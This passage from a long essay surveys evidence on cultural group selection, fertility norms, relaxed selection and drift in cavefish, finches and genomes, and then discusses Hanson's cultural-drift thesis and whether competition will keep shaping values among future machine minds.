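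At such rates, they estimated, a norm that helped groups survive could spread to most of a region in 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations. To go from one group in ten to nine in ten in that time, a norm would have to spare its groups an extra 10% to 20% risk of disappearing in each generation, and few norms can have that large an effect. On this estimate, cultural group selection could plausibly explain changes over thousands of years, but it is too slow to explain the rapid changes of the last two centuries unless norms spread through people copying more successful groups rather than through groups failing.

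Soltis and his co-authors measured how often groups disappeared but did not measure whether the survivors had more cooperative norms. It is also unclear which norms the losing groups would give up. Carlos Santana and three colleagues argued in 2016 that less successful groups usually adopt only some of their rivals' traits, as when converts mix a new religion with an old one. They added that group selection might not explain which traits these groups adopt. Less successful groups could therefore either copy or ignore a value that played no part in a rival's success.

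### Fairness to strangers

Henrich and co-authors (2010) looked for effects of culture on fairness in fifteen societies, from foragers and herders to wage-earners in Missouri. More than 2,000 people divided real money with anonymous partners. People offered more in communities that bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Members of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, also offered more. People in larger communities were more willing to give up money to punish a low offer.

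The researchers concluded that fairness towards strangers owes much to norms that developed along with markets, world religions and large settlements. This supports the claim that culture shapes values that might seem innate. The study doesn't show that groups with those values displaced others, because it compared societies at one time and did not observe them competing. People who are already fair may also find it easier to trade.

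Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) questioned whether such comparisons measure culture. They ran a public goods game in sixteen villages in India, all of the same ethnic group, the Pahari Korwa. Behaviour varied so much between villages that they attributed it to local demography and ecology instead of shared norms. Henrich and his colleagues disputed the comparison and maintained that culture explained differences in their own data.

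Tests of the religious part of the theory have had mixed results. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) asked nearly 600 people in eight communities to allocate coins in private. People who believed their god was more punitive and knew more about human conduct gave more to distant strangers of the same religion. A 2019 historical study reported that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large, so it could not have helped them grow. Critics found that the study had treated missing records of early beliefs as evidence that the beliefs were absent, and its authors retracted it from *Nature* in 2021.

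Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew (2020) ran a more direct test in nine clans from four herding peoples of Kenya, including the Turkana. They found that 10% to 20% of the variation in norms and beliefs lay between groups, and that people were more willing to cooperate with outsiders whose culture resembled their own. We would expect this if competition between cultural groups had shaped cooperation, but there are other possible explanations. For example, people may find it easier to trust those whose customs they understand.

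### What the critics dispute

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the broadest case against the theory in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Natural selection explains how blind copying over many generations can produce something that looks designed. In Pinker's view, very little of this applies to human groups. Empires spread by conquest rather than by copying themselves, and people invent customs for a purpose rather than through random mutation. He also doubts that people evolved to sacrifice themselves for large groups. Soldiers often fight because commanders force, deceive or reward them, which is better evidence of skill at manipulating others than of selfless devotion.

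Henrich replied that Pinker was trying to reject a useful tool. Separating selection within groups from selection among them helps researchers analyse events such as the extinction of groups in war or migration towards richer ones, even if these events can also be described in terms of individuals. As for manipulation, the theory doesn't assume that soldiers are selfless. The Turkana norm against cowardice changes what is in a warrior's interest, so it could spread among entirely selfish people.

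People's foresight is a harder problem for the theory. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, agrees that cultural groups compete but doubts that they do so as the models describe. Smith argues that people assess their group's norms and try to change them to suit themselves, rather than simply absorbing them and punishing whoever breaks them. Because people often do well when their group does well, especially in wartime, they often design rules that help the group. That would produce cooperative norms without centuries of group extinctions. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* uses simulations to show that a modest amount of punishment can benefit the punisher by turning free riders into useful partners, so cooperation can evolve without any competition among groups.

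If group selection maintains a costly norm, the norm has to benefit the group. If Smith is right, it also has to suit the people with the power to change it. On either account, concern for cattle has little protection. The moralists' rule could protect it within a group, but only until the members agreed to drop the rule or a stronger group replaced them.

### Small families and large ones

Fertility is the most direct test of whether values can last when they leave their holders with fewer descendants. In the 1960s women worldwide had about five children on average, and they now have slightly more than two. Rising incomes, falling child mortality and contraception explain part of the decline, but imitation also matters. Demographers at Princeton traced fertility decline across the provinces of Europe and found that it often followed boundaries of language and religion more closely than differences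 in wealth.

Brazilian television provides cleaner evidence because the Globo network reached different parts of the country at different times. Its soap operas showed families much smaller than those of most viewers. Eliana La Ferrara and two colleagues (2012) found that women had fewer children after the signal reached their area. The norm of small families was spreading from scriptwriters to viewers while reducing the number of children that those who adopted it had.

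Schooling has also spread despite being linked to lower fitness. Bostrom cites a 2001 finding that university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Education keeps spreading because people who have little of it often want more for their children. The same study found that Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions, so some norms raise fitness.

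The Shakers, a religious community that came to North America from England in 1774, are an extreme case. They lived communally, gave up sex, and relied on converts and orphans they took in for new members. They reached several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. Then converts became scarce, and most of the children they raised left as adults. By the 2020s only two or three Shakers remained, in Maine.

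The Hutterites also share property, but they regard large families as a blessing. Bostrom, citing research published in 1953, gives an average of nine children per woman. They grew from about 440 people in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, or more than 4% a year, almost entirely through births. They live in isolated colonies, and few leave. The comparison with the Shakers suggests that births are a more reliable source of members than recruitment, but it doesn't show that recruitment must fail. The Shakers lasted about 250 years without births, longer than most communes of any kind. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) found that religious communes in nineteenth-century America lasted longer if they demanded greater sacrifices of their members. Such demands may have kept out uncommitted people.

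A high birth rate increases a group's share of the population only if enough of the children stay. Some high-fertility groups are clearly gaining, even when people who left are not counted. The Amish in North America grew from about 180,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, and roughly 85% or more of their children join the church as adults. Ultra-Orthodox Jews rose from about 10% of Israel's population in 2009 to about 14% in 2024.

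Larger and less isolated religious populations often lose their advantage. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2025 that people without a religion rose from about 23% to 24% of the world's population between 2010 and 2020, although they are older and have fewer children than religious people. Enough people had left religion, mainly Christianity, to outweigh the difference in births. Which kind of group grows faster therefore depends heavily on how many children leave, which can change within a generation.

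We cannot safely project the growth of the Amish or the ultra-Orthodox far into the future. Hutterite families are now much smaller than they were in the 1950s, and ultra-Orthodox fertility has fallen from over seven children per woman to between six and seven. These groups also depend on a wider society for things such as defence and modern medicine, and may have to provide more of these themselves as their share of the population grows. Population size is also only one measure of success. A rich country with few children may have more influence than a poor one with many, and its values may spread through films, universities and immigration while its population shrinks.

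Recruitment can sustain a minority for a very long time. Buddhist monks and nuns have given up having children for more than two thousand years, and their orders have survived by recruiting from families that have them. The record for whole societies is much shorter. In France, where small families became common unusually early, births began to decline less than three centuries ago. That is about half the minimum time that Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated a useful norm would need to spread among the groups of New Guinea. Values that reduce their holders' fitness can last for centuries if the holders recruit and enforce well enough, but whether they can outlast competition among groups remains unsettled.

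## Is slack anything more than random drift?

Recruitment and punishment preserve a value despite selection against it. Slack only removes that selection, so what happens to the value next depends on something else. Millidge thinks it depends on chance, and that chance mostly produces "really strange things" that nobody values.

Byrnes replies that neither slack nor competition systematically produces goodness, but this does not challenge the description of slack given here. That description conflates how weakly an environment selects against departures from maximising fitness with what causes those departures.

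### A condition and a process

Slack is a condition of the environment, whereas drift is a process of change by chance. A formula from population genetics connects them. Suppose a valley always has *N* households, all with the same habits, until one household takes up a new habit that multiplies its expected number of heirs by 1 + *s*. If heirs copy the habit faithfully, the chance that it eventually spreads to the whole valley is about

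(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

For a harmful habit, *s* is negative. As *s* approaches zero, the formula approaches 1/*N*, because every household then has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all later households.

| Fitness lost through the new habit | Chance of taking over among 50 households | Chance of taking over among 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.09% |
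| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1.2% | About 4 in 100 billion |

In the larger valley, a habit that lowers fitness by 1% has practically no chance. Cutting the penalty to 0.01% raises its chance by a factor of more than twenty million, to about 90% of a harmless habit's chance. In the smaller valley, the habit has a fair chance even at the 1% penalty. As a rough guide, luck outweighs selection when the penalty multiplied by the number of households is well below 1.

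Slack allows drift, as small populations do, but it differs from drift. Fifty hungry households with no slack can still lose their songs by chance in a run of bad winters. A billion comfortable households can have a lot of slack and hardly any drift, because chance would take roughly a billion generations to spread a harmless habit from one household to all the others.

### What copying adds

The formula applies only once a new habit exists. If every household holds the same values, children copy them perfectly and nobody invents anything, there is no new habit for random drift to spread, so the values stay the same however much slack there is.

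Under full slack, a population changes at the rate at which harmless copying errors occur, whatever its size. If a fraction *u* of copies contain such an error, a population of *N* produces *N* × *u* new variants per generation, and each has a 1/*N* chance of taking over. Multiplying the two gives *u* replacements per generation, a result that Lanfear et al. (2014) call surprisingly robust. If one copy in a thousand contains a harmless error, for example, the population replaces its version about once in a thousand generations.

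Cultural copying can be far less accurate than that. *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents* cites an aviary study in which 12% of the elements in young birds' songs matched no tutor, and laboratory studies in which about half did not. If each generation replaced 12% of its elements at random, only 8% of the original song would remain after twenty generations. Human teaching is often more accurate, especially with writing, but few parents probably pass on their values with only one error in a thousand.

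The accuracy with which traits are copied can also decay. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the debate over neutral evolution, describes the "drift barrier" hypothesis that species with small populations have less refined machinery for copying and repairing DNA, because selection in them is too weak to perfect it. Similarly, if careless teaching by parents did no harm in a society, that society might become worse at teaching, and its other values would then change faster.

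Errors also tend to go one way more often than the other. Suppose music slightly lowers fitness in the valley of 1,000 households, and new habits are so rare that each one spreads to every household or dies out before the next appears. The valley then switches occasionally between all musical and all unmusical. The same formula gives the share of time it is musical in the long run.

| Which copying error is more common | Share of time musical if music lowers fitness by 1% | Share of time musical if music lowers fitness by 0.01% |
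|---|---|---|
| Dropping music, ten times as common | Practically none | 8% |
| Both equally common | Practically none | 45% |
| Taking up music, ten times as common | Practically none | 89% |

Under the full penalty, selection determines which values survive, whatever mistakes children tend to make in learning them. With slack, the outcome depends almost entirely on which mistake is easier to make. A taste that children pick up easily could spread, while a demanding value, such as scrupulous honesty about small debts, could fade even though selection didn't act against it.

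A model of a biological clock shows the same effect. In *Phenotype Design Space Provides a Mechanistic Framework Relating Molecular Parameters*, selection keeps one form of the clock common until the environment changes to constant light, where that form has no advantage. Over tens of millions of generations, the population spreads across all the possible forms, then gradually concentrates in the few that mutation produces most often. Mutation can reach these forms in many ways, so they become common even if they have no advantage.

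### Departures that someone chooses

Millidge claims that most directions away from the optimum are bad. This is true almost by definition if "bad" means less fit, but it doesn't follow that they are bad by the standards of the people who take them. The way of life that maximises fitness may be far from the one those people would choose, in which case they would prefer some departures from it.

Chance is still a poor way of finding those departures. Suppose a hundred numbers describe a way of life, and a group's current way of life is 10 units from the one its members would like best. If chance moves it one unit per generation in a random direction, about three steps in ten will be improvements. The other steps increase the distance by more than the improvements reduce it, so after a hundred generations it has typically grown to about 14 units. Random drift leads away from any fixed target,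 whether fitness or happiness, and to this extent Millidge is right.

But someone who can tell an improvement from a loss doesn't have to accept all ten steps. When a family that loves music spends a spare hour on the fiddle, it moves away from the fitness optimum. The family's preference caused that move, rather than chance or a difference in fitness, so it is neither drift nor selection. Millidge's argument applies to a lineage of plankton, which has no preferences to guide how it uses its slack, but it applies less well to anyone who already has preferences.

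The family's love of music still has to survive in its children, and slack can both hinder and help this. It removes the pressure that might have kept a useful value copied accurately, but it also gives parents time to teach, and institutions the means to keep records and compare copies. Carlsmith counted preventing value drift among the uses of resources that put a careful agent at a disadvantage, but an agent with slack has resources to spare for it.

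Whether agents use slack this way is an empirical question. Most of the evidence on what happens when a pressure eases comes from creatures that don't plan, so it shows what slack does without planning.

### Eyes in the dark

Sight in cave animals is the standard example of a trait that decays once it is no longer useful. Darwin attributed its loss to disuse. Biologists mostly study this loss in the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a small fish that has eyes in rivers but has lost them in about thirty caves. The two forms can interbreed, so researchers can trace the genes involved.

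*The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* sets out the rival explanations for the loss of eyes. In darkness, nothing removes mutations that damage the eyes, so these mutations may accumulate and spread by chance. Or eyes may be a burden in a cave, so fish without them leave more young.

Chance may have had enough time to replace a given working gene with a broken version in cave fish. In *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) use a formula for the probability that this has happened after *t* generations. For a small population, it comes to about 1 − e^(−*ut*), where *u* is the probability that a copy of the gene breaks in one generation. They suggest that *u* is about 1 in 100,000. The most comprehensive analysis puts the split between cave and river fish 161,000 to 191,000 generations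 ago, which makes the probability 80% to 85%. Another study puts the split only about 20,000 years ago, which would make the probability 18% at one generation a year.

Migration makes it harder to attribute cavefish blindness to chance. Sighted fish from the rivers still swim into some caves and bring working eye genes with them. Culver and colleagues report that in a model that includes this migration, chance can dominate only if immigration is rarer than mutation. For selection to dominate, the advantage of blindness has to be about 48 times the immigration rate.

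Eyes use a good deal of energy. According to *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, vision takes 15% of the resting metabolism of a one-gram fish and 5% of that of an 8.5-gram fish. But the saving comes late, because a cavefish embryo begins to build eyes before they degenerate. Food may also not be scarce everywhere. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a blind cavefish that finds its way by generating electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. A fish that can sustain this probably didn't lose its eyes to save energy, so the study attributes the loss to neutral change.

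A third explanation is that eyes disappeared because selection favoured something else controlled by the same genes. More activity by the gene *sonic hedgehog* gives an embryo more taste buds and makes its eyes degenerate. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* makes a similar case for swimming towards vibrations, which helps fish find prey in the dark. Stretches of DNA that affect this habit also affect eye size. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish may facilitate the evolution*, replied that the data don't show that one gene affects both traits, since neighbouring genes could produce the same pattern. The evidence for a shared gene is stronger for skin colour. When researchers disabled a single pigment gene in river fish, the fish turned albino and slept less. The gene also shows signs of selection in several caves.

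The largest genetic study so far supports selection. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) compared the genomes of 248 fish from eighteen caves and eight surface sites. They looked for selective sweeps, in which a useful variant spreads so fast that it carries neighbouring DNA with it and leaves a stretch of the genome with little variation. They found sweeps at genes for eyes, pigment, metabolism and other senses. The swept variants arose about 150,000 to 190,000 generations ago, close to when fish entered the caves, and the variants for lost traits were about the same age as those for gained traits. Slow decay would have spread the losses over a much longer period.

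A population collapse can leave genetic traces similar to those of selection, though Moran and colleagues allowed for past changes in population size. Their result also doesn't show why a variant at an eye gene was useful. The benefit might have come from its effect on something other than sight.

Another group of blind fish, in eastern North America, has a longer history. In *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes and the Age of Eastern North American Subterranean Ecosystems*, Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues (2025) found that these fish lost their eyes at least four times, and that their vision genes broke down over millions of years. The damage accumulated steadily enough for the researchers to use it to date the caves. In the same lineage, selection may well shrink the eye soon after fish enter a cave, while copying errors slowly ruin genes that no longer do anything. Culver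 and colleagues also think that both processes matter, and complain that most tests check for only one.

A cave is therefore a poor model of slack. Eyes have no benefit there but still use energy, so a fish that keeps them can be worse off than one that doesn't. The kind of slack that matters for values would let those who hold them keep them without being worse off.

### Traits that have lost their use

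Biologists use the term "relaxed selection" for the weakening or removal of a pressure that used to maintain a trait. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) point out that removing one pressure leaves all the others in place, and that what then happens to the trait depends on those.

| What remains after the old pressure has gone | What usually happens | Example |
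|---|---|---|
| Another use for the trait | It persists | Asexual bushcrickets no longer listen for mates but can still hear, perhaps to avoid bats |
| No use and no disadvantage | Errors erode it slowly | Male sexual traits in insects and other arthropods that now reproduce without sex |
| A disadvantage | Selection removes it, often quickly | Worms lost most of their resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a clean-up |

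In species that no longer reproduce sexually, female sexual traits shrink more than male ones, according to *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*. Maintaining these traits probably handicaps females, while males are so rare that selection hardly affects their traits. The worms' resistance may also have fallen because non-resistant worms moved in from cleaner water nearby.

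As late as the 1990s, biologists commonly assumed that useless traits were neutral and decayed gradually. Lahti and colleagues concluded that most studies that looked for selection against such traits found it. Researchers may look mainly where they expect to find such selection, so this doesn't establish that most useless traits reduce fitness, but it is evidence against treating every loss under relaxed selection as drift.

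Ground squirrels show how slowly some traits disappear once selection no longer maintains them. Around Lake Tahoe in California, where there are no dangerous snakes, squirrels have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom over an estimated 70,000 years, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about three million years, no longer do. Lahti and colleagues suggest that behaviour may outlast physical traits because the same brain circuits serve many purposes, so selection for one use preserves the others. Pigment genes provide some support. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* reports that in a Chinese cavefish, genes used mainly for colour have decayed much more than those that also have other functions.

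By analogy, a value connected to many others should last longest after its original advantage has gone. Suppose raiders once attacked the farming valley and then stopped coming. The habit of sitting up all night to watch for them would soon disappear, because it deprives people of sleep. Admiration for courage might last for centuries, since people also need courage to face illness, bad weather and overbearing neighbours.

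Losing an ability that seems useless can also be dangerous. *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations* describes bacteria that repeatedly lost large blocks of genes in a simple laboratory environment, where growth alternated with starvation and researchers supplied only one or two foods. The bacteria then grew faster on most foods because of the losses, so selection had favoured losing the genes. But they also coped less well with starvation, changes of food, an antibiotic and a toxic metal. As with Spiegelman's RNA, competition removed much that was not needed in the current surroundings, and more slack would have preserved some of it for longer.

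### A richer song

One case suggests that easier conditions can lead to more elaborate behaviour. About 250 years ago, bird-keepers brought a wild finch, the white-rumped munia, to Japan. Its domestic descendant, the Bengalese finch, sings a more varied song, with notes in a less predictable order. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, breeders selected the birds for fertility in captivity, not for song.

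*Self domestication and the evolution of language* offers two explanations for why Bengalese finches sing more complex songs than wild munias. First, wild munias need a simple, standard song so that they don't mate with related species and produce infertile young, a risk that caged finches don't face. As this explanation predicts, munias on Taiwan sing more complex songs where there are fewer birds of closely related species nearby. Second, Bengalese finches have lower levels of a stress hormone that affects the development of the song system, even compared with munias raised in captivity.

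Inaccurate copying contributes too. *Vocal learning* notes that Bengalese finches imitate only part of their tutors' songs and improvise the rest. This makes their songs more varied but less faithful to the tutors', as we would expect once copying errors stop being harmful. A wild bird that improvised might fail to find a mate.

Genetic evidence suggests that relaxed selection, new selection and drift all played some part. In *To Tame a Songbird*, Farias-Virgens, Peede and colleagues (2025) compared the genomes of eleven wild and eleven domestic birds. The wild birds carried signs of selection on genes related to stress and aggression. In the domestic birds those signs were weaker or missing, and new ones appeared at genes related to the rewards of company and food. The domestic birds had also lost much of their genetic variation, probably because a few birds founded the breed and keepers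 then bred small flocks. Nobody has measured how much each of the three causes contributed to the song.

A listener may well prefer the finch's song to the munia's, so easier conditions can produce things that people value. This is only modest support for slack, because the finches did not aim at a better song. But domestication has also produced decay. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* reports that farmyard geese, which hardly need to fly, have accumulated mutations in genes for carrying oxygen.

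### Genomes that grew

The geneticist Michael Lynch and his colleagues argue that complex life evolved partly because selection was too weak to remove surplus DNA. Among organisms with complex cells, genomes range from about two million DNA letters to nearly a trillion, and much of the difference is material with no known use. Lynch argues that extra DNA is slightly harmful because it has to be copied and gives damaging mutations another place to occur. Bacterial populations are so large that selection removes it. Animal and plant populations are far smaller, so drift lets it accumulate, just as a 0.01% penalty hardly holds back a new habit among 1,000 households. Later evolution could then turn some of the surplus into new genes and genetic switches.

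His main evidence was a comparison of about thirty species. *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?* reports that a measure combining population size and mutation rate explained 66% of the variation in genome size. But related species resemble one another, so thirty species are not thirty independent tests. *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, a 2011 follow-up, accepts that the theory is sound but finds no detectable effect once the statistics allow for shared ancestry.

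Larger studies support the critics. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, which covers 807 animal species, finds no sign that more drift leads to more transposable elements, the self-copying stretches of DNA that account for much of the difference in genome size. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (2026) also finds no significant link between effective population size and genome size, though it cites studies that found one within particular groups. Genomes can even shrink while selection is relaxed. *Human Follicular Mites*, which studies the mites that live in human hair follicles, reports relaxed selection on most of the genes tested along branches of the mites' family tree where genes were lost.

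The mechanism can work in simulations. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, self-copying computer programs evolved longer genomes in small and large populations than in medium-sized ones. The small populations kept slightly harmful additions by chance, while genomes in the large ones grew through rare useful additions. Either kind of addition could later become the basis of new abilities. Drift is therefore one of several possible sources of complexity, and the record of real genomes doesn't show that it was the main one. As in Alexander's fitness valleys, a harmful change leads to an improvement only if a useful change can follow it and selection can still spread that useful change.

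### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks that humanity is now in a position somewhat like the finches'. He argues that culture made humans successful because societies tried many different norms, and those with worse norms died out or copied better ones. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that this process keeps working only if societies have enough variety and selection, compared with how fast their surroundings change and how fast their norms change from within.

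Hanson believes that these conditions still hold for technology and business, where many firms try different things and bad ones fail. He thinks they no longer hold for norms that a whole society shares, such as its attitudes to marriage, schooling, religion and status. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises his reasons. The last few centuries have merged many peoples into far fewer cultures, and famine and war now destroy fewer of those cultures. Most change therefore happens inside cultures, where a change succeeds by attracting followers, whether or not it helps the society last. Hanson's main evidence that shared norms have become maladaptive is the worldwide fall in births.

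In the latest version of the thesis, he adds a history of which pressure was strongest at each stage. War kept farming societies adaptive, and then capitalism and rivalry between nations did the same. Since the Second World War, by his account, a fast-changing culture led by activists has grown strong enough to restrain both capitalism and national rivalry.

His argument translates fairly directly into the terms used for the valley. Merging cultures lowers *N*, peace and wealth reduce the penalty for a bad norm, and rapid internal change raises the rate at which new norms appear. With only ten cultures, the formula gives a norm with a 1% disadvantage about a 9% chance of spreading to all of them, compared with 10% for a harmless norm. The comparison is loose, because cultures don't reproduce like households, and one culture can copy a single norm from another while keeping the rest of its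 own. But it shows why a world with few cultures might keep a harmful norm for a long time.

Independent evidence on the value of variety is indirect. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, compared societies using folklore, music, images and surveys of attitudes, and concluded that differences in ancestral diversity contributed to how well societies could adapt. This fits Hanson's premise that variety helps, but it concerns differences that go back to prehistory and doesn't test whether the recent merging of cultures has done harm.

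Some of Hanson's readers object to the word "drift". One pointed out that the changes he describes have a direction, and saw them as multilevel selection, in which norms that spread well inside a culture weaken the culture as a whole. The reader has a point on the definitions used here. Hanson describes value drift, meaning change that nobody chose and that earlier generations would not have endorsed, and selection among norms can cause it as easily as chance can.

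Others doubt that the change happened without anyone choosing it. People argued for abolishing slavery and for educating girls, and their arguments persuaded many. If so, the resulting norms came from using slack on purpose, as the family with the fiddle did. Hanson replies in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that people reason mainly about means. Someone planning a journey searches for the best route, but culture has supplied the idea of what makes a route good. Such reasoning ultimately rests on abstract goals that no one reached by comparing alternatives. He adds that modern people increasingly reject customs they can't justify by deeper goals, so more of their behaviour depends on a few abstractions, which can also drift.

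This reply is right that reasoning has to start somewhere. But people do revise abstract goals that conflict with one another or with firm judgements about particular cases, and a goal that survives this testing is not random. Hanson's argument is stronger as a claim about fitness, because even excellent reasoning about justice doesn't ensure that a society that accepts it will have enough children or defend itself.

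It is also possible that people's basic values have hardly changed. Couples today may want much the same things as couples in 1800, including sex, comfort, respect and healthy children, but contraception and wealth have changed what those wants lead to. This is Bostrom's disequilibrium again, and Hanson comes close to it himself when he suggests that rich people are returning to foragers' attitudes. On this account, births fell because people had more room to satisfy old preferences.

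Random change should move separate societies in different directions, while shared preferences or good arguments should move them in the same direction. Births have fallen across countries with very different religions and governments, which suggests a common cause. But if the world's elites already share one culture, as Hanson believes, a single accidental change could have spread everywhere and produced the same pattern. Societies that grew rich while remaining culturally isolated would provide a better test, but there are very few.

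Hanson calls a norm "maladaptive" only in the sense that it reduces a culture's chances of lasting and growing. A reader who cares more about equality or the education of women than about the survival of their culture could accept his whole description without calling the result decay. They would still have reason to worry, because fewer people will hold those values if the culture shrinks. Hanson expects that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace it. He would rather restore competition among norms, mainly by letting markets govern more of life. He thinks something unusual like open inquiry can last only as part of a package that also helps its holders compete.

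## Will selection go on acting on values?

Hanson wants to restore competition among norms because he fears what happens without it. Many other writers on the far future expect competition to stop shaping values at some point. Selection can act on values only while agents differ in what they value, pass their values on, and succeed or fail partly because of them. If new differences stopped arising, or stopped affecting success, a value that reduces fitness could last as long as there were agents to hold it. If agents stopped passing their values on, selection would also stop, but any value could be lost.

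### A future that no one chose

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farmers could therefore outnumber foragers and take their land, even though early farmers were worse fed and more often ill. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, and humanity never had a way to decide collectively against it.

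A world government might prevent such a future by banning practices that bring an advantage but that people would rather do without. Separate powers might manage the same thing through strong agreements. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could escape an evolutionary future without any of these, which gives a lower limit on its probability:

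P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each of the three safeguards a 50% chance, given that the others have failed, should put the probability that selection goes on acting on values at 12.5% or more. To bring that minimum below 1%, they would need to be nearly 80% confident in each safeguard. The possibility that extinction comes first lowers the estimate, while the possibility that a world government exists but fails to control competition raises it.

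Agreements sometimes work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the arrangement themselves, which Alexander's fish farmers could not do. States find such agreements harder to keep. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and settle by giving it 60% of the disputed territory. The territory makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later.

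Assadi considers machines that rivals might build together to enforce a treaty, but also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows the danger. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

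Selection among institutions may be weak now partly because technology changes so quickly. As with Hutchinson's algae, conditions change before one competitor has replaced the others. Assadi points out that if technology eventually stops advancing, selection will have time to eliminate the less fit competitors.

### Copying without mistakes

Machine minds might avoid selection by copying their values almost perfectly. Bostrom suggests that they could check each copy against the original several times before running it, or encrypt their instructions so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the copy. Assadi adds that AI systems do not have to age or die, and that if a system's goals began to change, its owners could restore an earlier version.

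A calculation for the valley shows how accurate the copying of values would have to be. Suppose every household loves music at first, loving music lowers fitness by 1%, and a child of musical parents occasionally doesn't take it up. The population is so large that even rare errors happen somewhere in every generation.

| Chance that a copy loses the value | Generations until half the population has lost it |
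|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 226 |
| One in a million | 917 |
| One in a billion | 1,605 |

Making copying a thousand times more accurate adds only about 690 generations, because a single error is enough to start a lineage that then grows without further errors. Accuracy protects the value much better once errors are so rare that none is likely to happen. Three independent checks that each miss one error in a million would together miss one in 10¹⁸. Even if every copy contained an error before checking, an error would get through only about once in a billion generations in a population of a billion.

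However, perfect copying preserves every value in the population, including those of ruthless competitors. Bostrom thinks that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up their leisure to get ahead. If one mind in a million started with such values, and they gave it a 1% advantage per generation, its copies would make up half the population after about 1,375 generations, even with no copying errors.

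Besides copying errors, new values can arise as minds learn, gain abilities or exchange parts with one another. Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent all such changes without banning experiment and social reorganisation, a ban that would produce what he calls a "fossilized world". As a milder precaution, he suggests that a mind about to alter itself appoint a trusted copy to watch the process and reverse any change the original would not have approved.

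Precautions like this take time and effort, so they may themselves be a disadvantage. Mainly for this reason, an essay on whether values and competition will "decouple" puts the probability that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30%. Patient agents can copy a ruthless rival's strategy only if they can make sure that their successors will still want what they want. An agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can redesign itself and send out copies more freely. Similarly, countries whose colonies broke away have sometimes had more lasting influence than countries that never risked founding any.

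The essay predicts that agents will still care to some extent about their successors' values, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it has not really spread. Selection would settle on an intermediate degree of fidelity, leaving enough variation for selection to continue. The strength of this effect depends on how much fidelity puts an agent at a disadvantage. The extra instructions in Shulman's probes would slow them by about one part in a trillion, which hardly matters, but refusing for years to adopt a better design because no one can predict what it will come to value could be ruinous.

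### Changing what pays

If unwelcome variants keep arising, society could instead make them less successful. Bostrom points out that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine which ways of life spread. A government could ban the outsourcing of minds, but he would prefer it to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep consciousness and its pleasures. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most productive. He would not act against harmless agents, since mindless robots that made the world richer could leave more for everyone else.

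People who want a world with music could pay for it themselves, but Bostrom gives three reasons this might not be enough. Stronger rivals may steal what they own or get laws passed against them. Their descendants may lose interest. And a million people might each want music to survive into the distant future, see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, and spend the money on something else.

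A familiar objection to subsidies is that selection will still act between the powers that pay them and the powers that don't. The more the subsidies protect, the faster this happens. Suppose a tenth of the valley's households are musical, and a tax on the others lets them raise as many children as anyone else. Averaged over the whole valley, the loss is 0.1% per generation. A neighbouring valley that started at the same size, with no music and no tax, would need about 690 generations to become twice as large as the first. If every household in the first valley were musical, the neighbouring valley would need only about 69.

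So a local power can protect a small refuge for a long time, but a way of life that everyone shares is much harder to protect. Among humans, 690 generations would take more than 17,000 years, but Bostrom is thinking mainly of uploads, which might go through that many very quickly. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could give up some productivity without another power gaining on it.

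### One power and its price

A singleton need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a stable alliance and even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. It would still have to control competition among its members, since a faction that grew faster than the rest might eventually overturn the constitution. If it settled other stars, it could design every colonist to want to obey its basic laws and require the colonists to do the same for their descendants.

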